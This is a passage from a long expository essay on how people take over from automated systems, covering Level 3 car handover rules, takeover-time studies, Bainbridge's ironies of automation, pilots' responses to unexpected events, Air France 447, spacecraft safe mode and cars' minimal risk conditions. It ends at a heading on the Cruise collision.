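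These rules apply to vehicles and manufacturers, so they shape the fallback user's role mainly through what the car has to check. The user has to be available when the car issues a takeover request and then become "suitably engaged", which in the adopted text includes touching the steering wheel and looking at an area relevant to driving. Drafting papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) define that area as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display, and allow that looking at a single zone may be enough in some situations. A glance at the speedometer could apparently count, although it would not show the driver the traffic.

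In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed a set of amendments to the handover rules. The summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show what they consider missing or unclear:

- The text does not clearly define when a handover that the car initiates begins.
- A manufacturer could misread it as requiring the car to hand over whenever the user asks, even if the user is not ready.
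- The proposers want stronger warnings when the user does not re-engage, and they want the car to suspend films and similar activities when the handover starts.
- If the time runs out and the user is still not suitably engaged, they want the car to end the handover and go to a mitigated risk condition.
- If there is too little time for a handover in the first place, the car should go to that condition directly.

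The proposers want stricter rules, so their account of the gaps may be somewhat pessimistic. Still, Regulation No. 157 already requires vehicles to strengthen their warnings after four seconds and to suspend screens, and the newer rules evidently don't spell these requirements out. The newer rules also seem to leave the length of the handover to each manufacturer's safety case, whereas Regulation No. 157 sets ten seconds. Leaving it to the manufacturer is more flexible, since a truck in snow and a car in a traffic jam need different times, but the regulator then has to judge the manufacturer's choice, as with the ODD. A work plan on GlobalAutoRegs schedules final drafts of the next amendments for January 2029 at the latest.

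### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages had a mean of about 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they were holding a phone or tablet.

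The 2.7 seconds partly reflects how researchers design these experiments. Many put an obstacle a few seconds ahead, and participants respond faster when they have less time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed that pressure in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. Twenty-six people drove a simulator at 70 mph, and the car prompted them to take over at random moments with nothing dangerous ahead. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had been doing nothing else and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds.

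Ten seconds is therefore enough for a typical driver but not for everyone. The slowest drivers matter most to a designer, because a large fleet will have many of them. If one driver in 50 needed more than ten seconds, then each month a fleet that issued a million transition demands could have 20,000 stops on motorways.

Some of the slowest drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, and stronger warnings should shorten their times. But other features of the experiments make drivers look quicker than they will be in practice. Participants know that a researcher is watching and that a request to take over will probably come within the hour, while someone who has used the feature for a year without trouble may be half asleep.

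### Touching the controls and understanding the road

A driver who has taken hold of the wheel may not yet know what is happening around the car. ISO describes the return to manual driving at three levels: sensory (looking at the road), motor (getting hands and feet to the controls) and cognitive (understanding the situation). Most takeover times are based on the driver's eyes and hands because cameras and wheel sensors can record them. The driver's understanding is harder to observe and usually comes last.

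In a 2013 simulator experiment, Gold and colleagues gave drivers who had been using a tablet five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle in their lane. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but braked more and checked their mirrors less, so takeover time alone is an incomplete measure of how well they took control.

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured understanding more directly. They showed people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting from 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judge their speeds. Placement improved with longer clips until about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants did not have to drive, so the exact times may not carry over to a real handover, but drivers probably still learn where the cars are before they can judge their speeds well. A driver needs to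 know both positions and speeds to change lanes.

Steering also takes time to settle. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to stabilise their lane position. ISO accordingly counts both the driver's first intervention and a later stabilisation phase as part of the takeover.

If a driver takes control three seconds after the demand but needs ten to form a reasonable picture of the traffic, the car travels for seven seconds, or about 250 metres at 130 km/h, with a driver who doesn't fully know where the other cars are. Regulation No. 157's check on attention shortens this gap only a little, since a driver can pass it by looking ahead. The gap matters most when the car hands over because of something complicated, such as roadworks, and hardly matters on an empty straight road.

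Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a paper on how machines should plan when they depend on people, cites research on the same problem in ordinary driving, which found that drivers who don't scan a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it fail to slow down enough. He concludes that a transfer of control must leave the driver time to look around before having to act.

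### When a transfer fails

Zilberstein mainly asks what a machine can guarantee if the person responds late, wrongly or not at all. He calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate by itself in some conditions but may need a person to reach its goal. Such a system is in a live state if it can still reach the goal, with human help if necessary, and at a dead end if it can't. A Mars rover waiting in safe mode with a charged battery is in a live state. If its battery is empty and it can't recharge, it is at a dead end.

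Zilberstein calls semi-autonomous systems type I if they plan as if nobody could help them. The Curiosity rover is one, because it stops and waits for engineers to make a new plan. A type II system includes human actions in its own plans, along with the chance that the person is slow or makes a mistake. Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always keeps itself in a safe state, given a stated model of how people behave, and weak if it doesn't. Under this model, people eventually act but may take a long time.

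One way to write this condition is to look for a set *K* of live states that includes the starting state. The system is strong if the following holds:

for every state *s* in *K*, there is an action *a* such that, for every human response *h* in the model, next(*s*, *a*, *h*) is in *K*

In the model, the machine must always have a move that keeps it safe whatever the person does next, even if the person does nothing for now.

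A car approaching a motorway exit at 130 km/h illustrates the condition. At 524 metres from the exit, it can give the driver ten seconds and still stop in time. At 300 metres it can't give the full ten seconds, but it remains in *K* because it can still stop if it brakes soon. At 100 metres it can't stop in time when braking at 4 metres per second squared, and if the driver does nothing it will leave the permitted road at speed. The regulation's deadline for planned events keeps the car well inside *K*, and the margin is the time reserved for the driver.

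The guarantee depends on the model of the person. A car may be strong if the driver sleeps through the demand but weak if the driver wakes in a panic and swerves. Zilberstein suggests that a strong system should override human actions that lead to dead ends. Regulation No. 157 similarly allows a car to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The guarantee also depends on how the designer defines a safe state. A car stopped in the fast lane is in a live state because it can still complete its trip once somebody drives it on, but a truck may hit it before then.

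No such guarantee applies after a severe failure. Under the regulation, a system that can no longer meet its requirements after a failure like this should aim only to make a safe transfer of control possible. A car that has lost its brakes may have no safe move at all. Designers can make this situation rarer by duplicating the brakes and steering.

Computing *K* for real traffic is also hard, because there are too many possible states to plan for each one. Zilberstein proposes that the machine first make sure it can stay in a live state, then look for the most efficient way to its goal. He hypothesizes that a fairly small plan will often be enough for safety even if it doesn't cover the whole task, but the paper does not report a test of this.

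### Should cars rely on a human fallback?

Critics of Level 3 can turn Zilberstein's condition into a dilemma. Either the car can always stop safely without the driver, and so does not need the driver for safety, or its safety depends on someone the manufacturer has told to stop paying attention.

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, dropped features that needed a driver to step in, according to John Krafcik, then its chief executive. He told reporters in 2017 that people had been filmed in tests a few years earlier napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at motorway speed. He said it was hard for them to take over because they had lost awareness of the situation. Those people were supposed to be watching the road, so the tests are better evidence against Level 2 than against a car that allows its driver to look away. Waymo also had a commercial interest in concluding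 that cars should not rely on drivers to take over.

The best reply to the dilemma is that safety is a matter of degree. Stopping in a motorway lane is much safer than driving on blindly but more dangerous than having an alert driver continue, so a driver who usually responds makes such stops rare. Suppose drivers miss one demand in 100, and one stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. A car that always stopped would have 100 crashes per 100,000 demands, while a car that stopped only when its driver missed a demand would have one crash from those stops.

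That calculation leaves out crashes among drivers who do respond. If one takeover in 10,000 leads to a crash because the driver has not yet understood the situation, this adds about ten crashes per 100,000 demands. Handing over to the driver is still much safer than stopping every time, but most of the remaining crashes come from handovers that count as successful by the usual measure. These figures are invented, and nobody has published enough data from Level 3 cars on the road to replace them. The comparison also changes if the car can reach the hard shoulder, because stopping there is safer than stopping in a lane.

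Manufacturers who sell Level 3 features have mostly limited the problem by restricting the ODD. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The system has duplicate steering and braking and a camera that watches the driver, and it gives the driver ten seconds to take over. At 60 km/h the car covers 167 metres in that time, usually behind a slow vehicle. In late 2024 German regulators approved a version for up to 95 km/h, which means covering 264 metres in ten seconds. Mercedes argues that the driver gains free time and that the car stops by itself if the driver doesn't respond. BMW introduced a similar feature in its 7 Series in 2024, also limited to 60 km/h. Honda was first, in 2021, but leased only about 100 cars with the feature in Japan.

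These limits make the feature safer but less useful, and sales have suffered. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, the owner of Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 system because of cost, technical difficulty and doubts about demand. In January 2026 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class for the time being, and the company turned to a Level 2 system that works in more places but requires the driver to watch the road. Drivers may be no safer with that system, because Level 2 doesn't give them ten seconds to take over.

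Other companies and governments are still moving towards Level 3. In December 2025, China approved its first two Level 3 models, a Changan for up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for up to 80 km/h, each on specified roads. General Motors has said that in 2028 it will offer a motorway feature that lets drivers look away from the road, starting with an electric Cadillac.

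## How well people handle off-nominal events while supervising automation

A driver who receives a transition demand at least knows that something needs attention. People who supervise an autopilot, a chemical plant or a Level 2 car may get no request, or several alarms at once. They have to notice the problem, work out what it is, and then do by hand a job the machine normally does.

### Bainbridge's argument

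The classic account of why this is hard is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process plants, where automatic controllers ran normal operation and people took over in abnormal conditions. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest. What remains tends to include the abnormal conditions, because these are the hardest to specify.
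2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. One who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.
3. Taking over also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People acquire it by acting and seeing the results, and they recall it easily only if they use it often.
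4. A good decision depends on knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone who has to act at once can't.
5. Monitoring does not keep people ready, because even a motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour.

When the machine fails, the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but is likely to be neither. Better automation makes this worse because it gives the operator less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She also expected some of the effect to be delayed, because many operators in 1983 had learned their skills on manual plants and the next generation would not have those skills.

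Alarms solve part of the monitoring problem, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system fails. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it was installed because it decides faster and considers more factors than they can. Bainbridge supported these claims with a few studies of operators and a good deal of reasoning, so her premises need testing.

### Testing people with surprises

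To test how people handle unexpected events, researchers have to surprise them, which is difficult to do more than once. A pilot who has already encountered one aircraft crossing the taxiway in a simulator will watch for another.

Foyle and Hooey had met engineers who included too few off-nominal events in their tests and others who included too many. One engineer would accept them only in the last trial, fearing that they would contaminate the normal data. Two other teams, testing alerting systems, included an event that warranted an alert in all or about 90 per cent of their trials so as not to waste simulator time. Participants in such a test soon learn to sit and wait for the alert, which users do not do in service.

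Foyle and Hooey's design has three parts. In the training trials, pilots meet an off-nominal event only if they need to learn how to respond to it, as with stop lights that are not standard at airports. In the main trials, 80 to 90 per cent of scenarios are nominal and 10 to 20 per cent contain an event of low or moderate disruptiveness, so pilots come to expect that things will work. A final trial, after the main ones, contains the one event that would spoil any trial that followed it.

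The nominal trials also serve as a baseline. If a pilot taxis at the same speed just before an event as in the nominal trials, the pilot was doing the task normally until then, and any change afterwards is probably due to the event.

The final trial yields only one observation per person, as Foyle and Hooey acknowledge. If 20 pilots each face one surprise and 10 miss it, the estimated miss rate is 50 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 72 per cent. A single experiment of that size can hardly show whether one display is better than another.

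### What pilots miss

Pooling many small experiments is one way around this. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 studies in which pilots met an off-nominal event that they had neither trained for nor been warned about. It included only events that had a clear beginning and called for a measurable response, such as a warning light, an aircraft on the runway or a wrong clearance from a controller. Pilots missed 32 per cent of the events, although every one was plainly visible or audible to a pilot who attended to it.

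The method adds up misses and opportunities across studies. If one study found 1 miss in 5 and another 30 in 50, the pooled rate is 31 in 55, or 56 per cent, whereas the average of the two rates is 40 per cent. The researchers then used chi-squared tests to check whether the rates differed between conditions by more than chance would explain.

| Comparison | Miss rate | Miss rate in the comparison group |
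|---|---|---|
| First off-nominal event, against later ones | 48% | 29% |
| First event outside the window, against later ones there | 50% | 23% |
| With a highway-in-the-sky display, against without | 45% | 22% |
| With a head-up display, against without | 39% | 31% |
| Wrong clearance by text message only, against text and voice | 69% | 38% |
| Wrong clearance with a picture of the route, against without | 64% | 65% |

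A highway-in-the-sky display draws the planned flight path as a tunnel for the pilot to follow. In these studies it was on the instrument panel, and all the events compared happened outside the window. Hooey and colleagues suggest that the display kept pilots looking inside the cockpit and narrowed their attention. Pilots missed 55 per cent of the first, truly surprising events with the display and 33 per cent without it.

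Pooling studies can produce a difference that appears in none of them. Suppose one study uses a subtle event and tests 40 pilots with a display and 10 without, and 60 per cent of each group miss it. Another uses an obvious event and tests 10 pilots with the display and 40 without, and 20 per cent of each group miss it. The display makes no difference in either study, but in the pooled data pilots with the display miss 26 out of 50 events and those without it miss 14 out of 50, a gap of 24 percentage points. This problem is small if most studies tested both conditions on similar numbers of pilots. Hooey and colleagues acknowledge that the pooled studies may differ, for example in pilot experience. The chi-squared tests also assume that every event is independent, although many of the later events involved pilots who had already faced an earlier one.

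There are other reasons not to apply the 32 per cent directly to airliners. All the data came from simulators, many studies used a single private pilot, and a second pilot would probably catch some of what the first missed. On the other hand, the studies left out events that pilots had to diagnose, which is harder than noticing a light. *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events* (Gore, Hooey and colleagues, 2010), the full NASA report on the same project, also lists small sample size as a limit.

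The figures support Bainbridge's view of monitoring only indirectly. None of these displays flies the aircraft, so the study does not measure what happens when a machine has been doing the work. It is good evidence, though, that people overlook plain but unexpected events and that a compelling display can make this worse. Even pilots without the highway in the sky missed more than a fifth of the events.

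### Out of the loop

Researchers call this being "out of the loop". In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that recommends choices. The help ranged from none to full automation. When the expert system failed and they had to continue alone, those with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on, took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on information to passively receiving it, which fits Bainbridge's point that people learn about a process by controlling it.

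How well people recover from an automation failure also depends on which part of the task the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber tested several levels of automation with 30 people. People performed best in normal conditions when the machine carried out the actions, but this also made them worse at recovering when the automation failed. When the machine made the decisions instead, they reported less workload and had better situation awareness, but their performance improved only slightly.

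Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found the same trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but it worsened performance when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only presenting information.

Many of those experiments used students and simplified tasks. But Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment had not properly tested it. The trade-off is well supported for novices in the laboratory, but it is still unsettled whether it is as large for experienced crews in a complex plant. Professionals have training and colleagues to rely on, and their jobs involve more than monitoring.

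Evidence on skill decay also complicates Bainbridge's second premise. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation step by step. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even in those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade, but the mental skills seem to fade more.

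Training can hide this weakness. In an earlier experiment, Casner and two colleagues (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with abnormal events such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded promptly and similarly when the events came in the form they knew from their regular checks. When the same kinds of event came unexpectedly, their responses were slower, varied widely and were sometimes wrong. A pilot can therefore pass the check every six months without being ready for an unexpected event. The two experiments, with 18 and 16 pilots, were too small to give a reliable failure rate, but both tested working professionals.

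### Air France 447

People often cite Air France flight 447 in support of Bainbridge. The A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. The captain had left for his rest break about eight minutes before the trouble began, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders in its 2012 final report.

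Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, and at 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust. The flight controls switched to a reduced mode, as they did on the Jetstar flight. The co-pilot on the right took over. The aircraft rolled from side to side as he tried to level the wings, and he pulled the nose up. A stall warning sounded briefly. About ten seconds after the disconnection, the other co-pilot said they had lost the airspeeds, but neither called for the procedure that covers this. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000 and lost speed.

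After 46 seconds the stall warning came on again and sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust but kept pulling back, which held the aircraft in the stall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was falling at some 10,000 feet a minute. The warning stopped at about the same time because the measured speed had dropped so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings it depended on as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to set it off. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and nobody survived.

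The ice had disturbed the airspeed readings for about a minute at most. The BEA concluded that the crew never identified the stall, and that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

Much of this matches Bainbridge's premises. The pilot overcorrected in a task he had not practised, and the captain arrived 90 seconds into the situation with almost no time to understand it. But the stall warning's logic also misled the crew, and better-practised pilots might have struggled with that too.

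Other crews had experienced the same failure and survived. William Voss, then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, wrote that such probe failures were too rare for one airline to notice a pattern, and that a dozen or so similar cases emerged once everyone shared their data after the crash. If those were all the cases, about one in 13 ended in a crash. The real share is probably smaller, since crews that recover within seconds may not report much, but it would still be high for an event that Airbus had anticipated and written a procedure for.

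### What crews get right

Accident investigations, like the Risø reviews, leave out the events that somebody dealt with in time. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue in the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that this omission distorts decisions about automation. Analysts find human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents, and some companies conclude that removing the pilot would remove most of the danger, ignoring the accidents that pilots prevent.

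The report cites a finding by an FAA and aviation industry working group that crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of flights. The report also puts the chance of a fatal accident at about one in five million passenger jet flights. Together, these figures imply about a million malfunctions for every fatal accident. If an automatic replacement for the crew handled all but one in 100,000 of those malfunctions, and each one it missed caused a fatal accident, there would be ten times as many fatal accidents as now.

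That is a worst case. The 20 per cent figure does not measure how serious the malfunctions were, and many were probably minor faults that would have harmed nobody if the crew had ignored them. The figure shows that crews routinely handle off-nominal events, but not how many disasters they avert.

Holbrook and colleagues also cite a study of more than ten million arrivals at 32 US airports. Only 12.4 per cent stayed on the published route throughout, within 300 feet vertically and a mile to either side. Some of the rest may have been avoiding storms or adjusting to other traffic. By the definition in NASA's software handbook, most arrivals would count as off-nominal, and almost all of those ended safely.

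*Evaluating the Use of High-Fidelity Simulator Research Methods* (Stephens, Prinzel and colleagues, 2021) compares estimates of how many arrivals at Charlotte airport in North Carolina deviated from the published route. Controllers estimated 30 per cent and pilots 43 per cent, but flight tracks showed 84 per cent. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since a pilot who follows a controller's new instruction may not think of it as a deviation. People may also adapt so routinely that they stop noticing, which would make adaptation hard to study through interviews or incident reports.

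Stephens and colleagues planned to observe directly how pilots handle ordinary disturbances, such as tailwinds and misheard clearances, by having 12 airline crews fly seven simulated arrivals. In trials of the scenarios with four crews, an expert's preliminary impression was that crews who responded early dealt with threats before they became serious. The researchers call existing measures of this kind of performance immature.

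*The ironies of human factors* (2025), which borrows from Bainbridge's title, takes the point further. Human factors engineers usually treat variation in how people work as a fault to control with training, procedures and automation. The paper argues that few of these solutions would work if people didn't adapt their work to make them fit. This is plausible, but the same freedom also allows errors, such as the flight 447 pilot pulling the nose up.

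Serious emergencies provide more direct evidence. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), an FAA-sponsored report, examines 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. In July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232 burst and disabled all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots without normal steering. They had no procedure for this because the designers had thought losing all three systems was practically impossible. The crew learned to steer by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, about 45 minutes later. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

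Sarter and colleagues conclude that crews contribute most when they recognise that a checklist does not fit the situation or when they work out a new solution by trial and error. They chose cases that ended comparatively well, whereas accident reviews are biased towards cases that ended badly, so neither kind of collection can be used to estimate how often crews succeed.

Much of the difference in how well people handle off-nominal events comes from how much time they have. When an engine burst on Qantas flight 32 in 2010, the A380's crew stayed in the air and spent about 50 minutes working through many fault messages before preparing to land. The crew of Air France flight 447 lost control within about a minute. Bainbridge likewise described people as impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed but less effective under time pressure.

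### Which remedies have evidence

Some of the clearest figures concern forewarning. Hooey and colleagues attribute the drop from 48 to 29 per cent to pilots knowing that something might happen, and suggest reminding them of places with frequent runway conflicts or bird strikes. But nobody in that comparison was explicitly warned. The pilots had already met one event, which also gave them practice. A reminder on a briefing sheet may help less, and pilots could learn to ignore reminders about events that never happen.

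Some simple changes in procedure may also help. Pilots missed wrong clearances far less often when a voice accompanied the text, so Hooey and colleagues favour having crews read text clearances aloud. They also suggest that one pilot look outside while the other uses a head-up or highway-in-the-sky display. Neither proposal came from an experiment on the procedure itself.

In small experiments, pilots who practised varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a later surprise in the simulator than pilots who practised predictable ones. Since 2019 the FAA has required US airlines to give pilots simulator practice in recovering from full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed. This practice fills the gap that the BEA identified, but it may have the weakness that Casner found if pilots know which exercise comes next.

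Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for checklists to cover, so pilots need practice in solving problems flexibly. Bainbridge had similarly proposed training in general strategies, because no one can simulate an unknown fault. Part of the same research group as Hancock and Cruit then proposed a way to test such training in *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses* (Cruit, Kochan and colleagues, 2022). The paper recommends scenarios and scoring methods but leaves validation to later work, so the case for flexible training still rests mostly on reasoning.

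Keeping people active has more support from laboratory experiments, in which participants who kept part of the task recovered better. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impossible. Handing the actions back to a person gives up some everyday performance in exchange for better preparation for a rare failure. Keeping people active can also backfire. In one experiment Bainbridge describes, computer advice made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

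She also advised designers to make automation monitor for unusual corrections and fail in an obvious way, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. For failures that develop within seconds, too fast for a person to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. She wrote that if designers can't achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

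## What the machine does when no human takes over

A machine needs to respond automatically to very fast failures, as Bainbridge wanted, and also when its supervisor is asleep, out of radio contact or on another planet. To do this, it needs a state in which it can wait safely and a rule for when to move to that state.

### Spacecraft: fault protection and safe mode

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions, call a spacecraft's automatic responses "fault protection." According to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, the spacecraft should handle a fault by itself only if a response from the ground isn't practical or if the response must come within a set time. The ground team handles all other faults. In both cases, the team also diagnoses the failure and returns the spacecraft to nominal operation.

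Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004 to 2017, had to respond to some faults on its own because its signals took more than an hour to reach Earth. If a valve had failed to close after Cassini repressurised its fuel tanks, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first warning arrived.

JPL arranges these responses in layers. A subsystem, such as the radio, handles its own faults if it can do so without affecting others. Software on the main computer handles faults that affect the whole spacecraft. Its general-purpose response is safe mode, in which the spacecraft turns off all nonessential devices, stops running its current list of commands and turns to an orientation that keeps its temperature within limits. It also switches to a low-gain antenna, which is slow but doesn't have to point precisely at Earth. The spacecraft must be able to stay in this state for a set period,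 originally two weeks for Cassini, while engineers work out what went wrong.

Safe mode can't run if the main computer has no power, so Cassini had a deeper layer of fault protection in its power electronics. If one of the spacecraft's three generators shorted and the voltage dropped, this layer isolated all three, turned off non-essential devices, restored the voltage and restarted the essential equipment. The main computer then reconnected the healthy generators and put the spacecraft into safe mode.

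Cassini also had an automatic response to losing contact with Earth. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) describes a timer that counted down from several days and restarted whenever a command arrived. If it reached zero, the spacecraft entered safe mode and waited 15 hours for the ground to try again. If no command came, it began swapping its radio units for spares, pausing five to seven hours after each group of changes. After about five days and 20 hours, it switched to its spare main computer, which started the routine again. The routine ended only when a command got through, and the spacecraft then kept the configuration that had worked.

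A command-loss timer runs out whether the receiver is broken or controllers have sent no commands. In April 1978 controllers failed to send an expected command to Voyager 2, which was on its way to Jupiter. The timer ran out and the spacecraft switched to its backup receiver, which was faulty. It later switched back, but the main receiver soon failed for good, and Voyager 2 has depended on the faulty backup ever since.

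Morgan lists the six times that Cassini had entered safe mode when she wrote:

| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | Misalignment between the main star sensor and its spare |
| January 1999 | An attitude-control setting that was too sensitive |
| May 2001 | Operators left a telemetry setting out of the commands |
| May 2003 | Operators left a pointing direction out of the commands |
| September 2007 | A cosmic ray turned off a radio amplifier |
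| November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command from Earth |

According to Morgan's earlier paper, JPL generally doesn't require fault protection to cover operator or design errors. Yet operators caused two of the six events, and the 1999 setting looks like a design error. Safe mode still worked because its response doesn't depend on the cause. It is less reliable when separate faults occur together, because the software is designed for one fault at a time and treats further alarms during a response as symptoms of the first fault.

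The division of work also changed during the mission. Once Cassini reached Saturn, it had to correct its course three times on every loop, and a two-week recovery could have made it miss its planned route. Safe mode slowed the recovery because the spacecraft sent data at only 5 bits per second, so 100,000 bits of diagnostic data would take about five and a half hours. Engineers added a response that ran an hour after safe mode and raised the rate to 1,896 bits per second, which would send the same data in under a minute.

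The team made a similar change for Cassini's 192 power switches, which cosmic rays occasionally tripped. One trip in 2005 briefly cut off contact. The ground team dealt with the trips itself at first, but after learning that they would recur, it wrote software so that the spacecraft could respond. The software checked one switch per second and responded if it found the same switch tripped on three consecutive passes. For one instrument, it turned the switch off and started a heater to keep the instrument from getting too cold.

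### Cars: the minimal risk condition

The minimal risk condition is the automotive equivalent of a spacecraft's safe mode. It is harder to define because a stopped car can still cause a crash, whereas a spacecraft in safe mode is unlikely to be hit by anything. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in a glossary from the British standards body, went through two versions in six months. In January it defined the term as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised". By June the definition was a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The second version is more realistic, since a car can stop in the fast lane without minimising the risk.

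The international standard *ISO 23793-1*, as summarised by iTeh Standards (2024), covers several ways for a car to stop, including a straight stop, a stop within the lane and a stop on the shoulder. The difference between the first two matters on bends. A car braking from 60 km/h at 4 metres per second squared travels about 35 metres before stopping. If it can't steer on a bend with a radius of 250 metres, it drifts about 2.4 metres sideways, which puts it well into the next lane.

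In its interim paper *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, prefers that a car park outside the traffic lanes. It accepts a stop in the car's own path when nothing better is possible, for example when an axle breaks, the road is flooded, or an insect swarm blocks several sensors at once. A car that has lost its main power in a traffic jam may use up its reserve battery before it can reach the side of the road. The consortium therefore recommends that a car always keep enough sensing, steering and power for a controlled stop, and be able to hold itself still afterwards without power.

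Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argues on the website of the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that SAE's definition of "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous. SAE lets the condition vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances. Smith would split the term in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state the automated system can reach given all constraints, including its own damage or poor design. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state a working system should reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road.

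| Event | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in lane | Stop in lane |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in lane | Stop in lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder |

In the deer example, stopping in the lane may be the best the damaged system can do, but the system has still failed. Under SAE's wording, the stop could count as a success.

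The ambiguity also undermines the SAE levels. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. If that condition is whatever stop the system can manage, then any system that reliably stops is Level 4, even one that can only stop in its own lane, and Level 3 ceases to exist. Smith's expected condition requires at least a stop outside the traffic lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

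Smith admits that his proposal requires a line between the automated system and the rest of the vehicle, and that a part such as a brake actuator could fall on either side. This difficulty doesn't affect the deer example, because the sensors clearly belong to the automated system.

The 2026 UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is more modest than "minimal" but does not answer Smith's question. According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements establish when a car must reach this condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under the guidance, the car should stop completely and apply the parking brake. Examples of stopping places in the guidance are the lane, the shoulder, a place off the highway and the nearest parking space.

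In April 2026, SAE proposed stricter guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Every automated feature, with or without a fallback user, would have to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving its ODD. A second SAE paper, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a minimal risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop. The rules also don't define an unsafe place. A vehicle model that regularly stopped in live lanes might therefore generate few reports until there was a collision.

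### The Cruise collision

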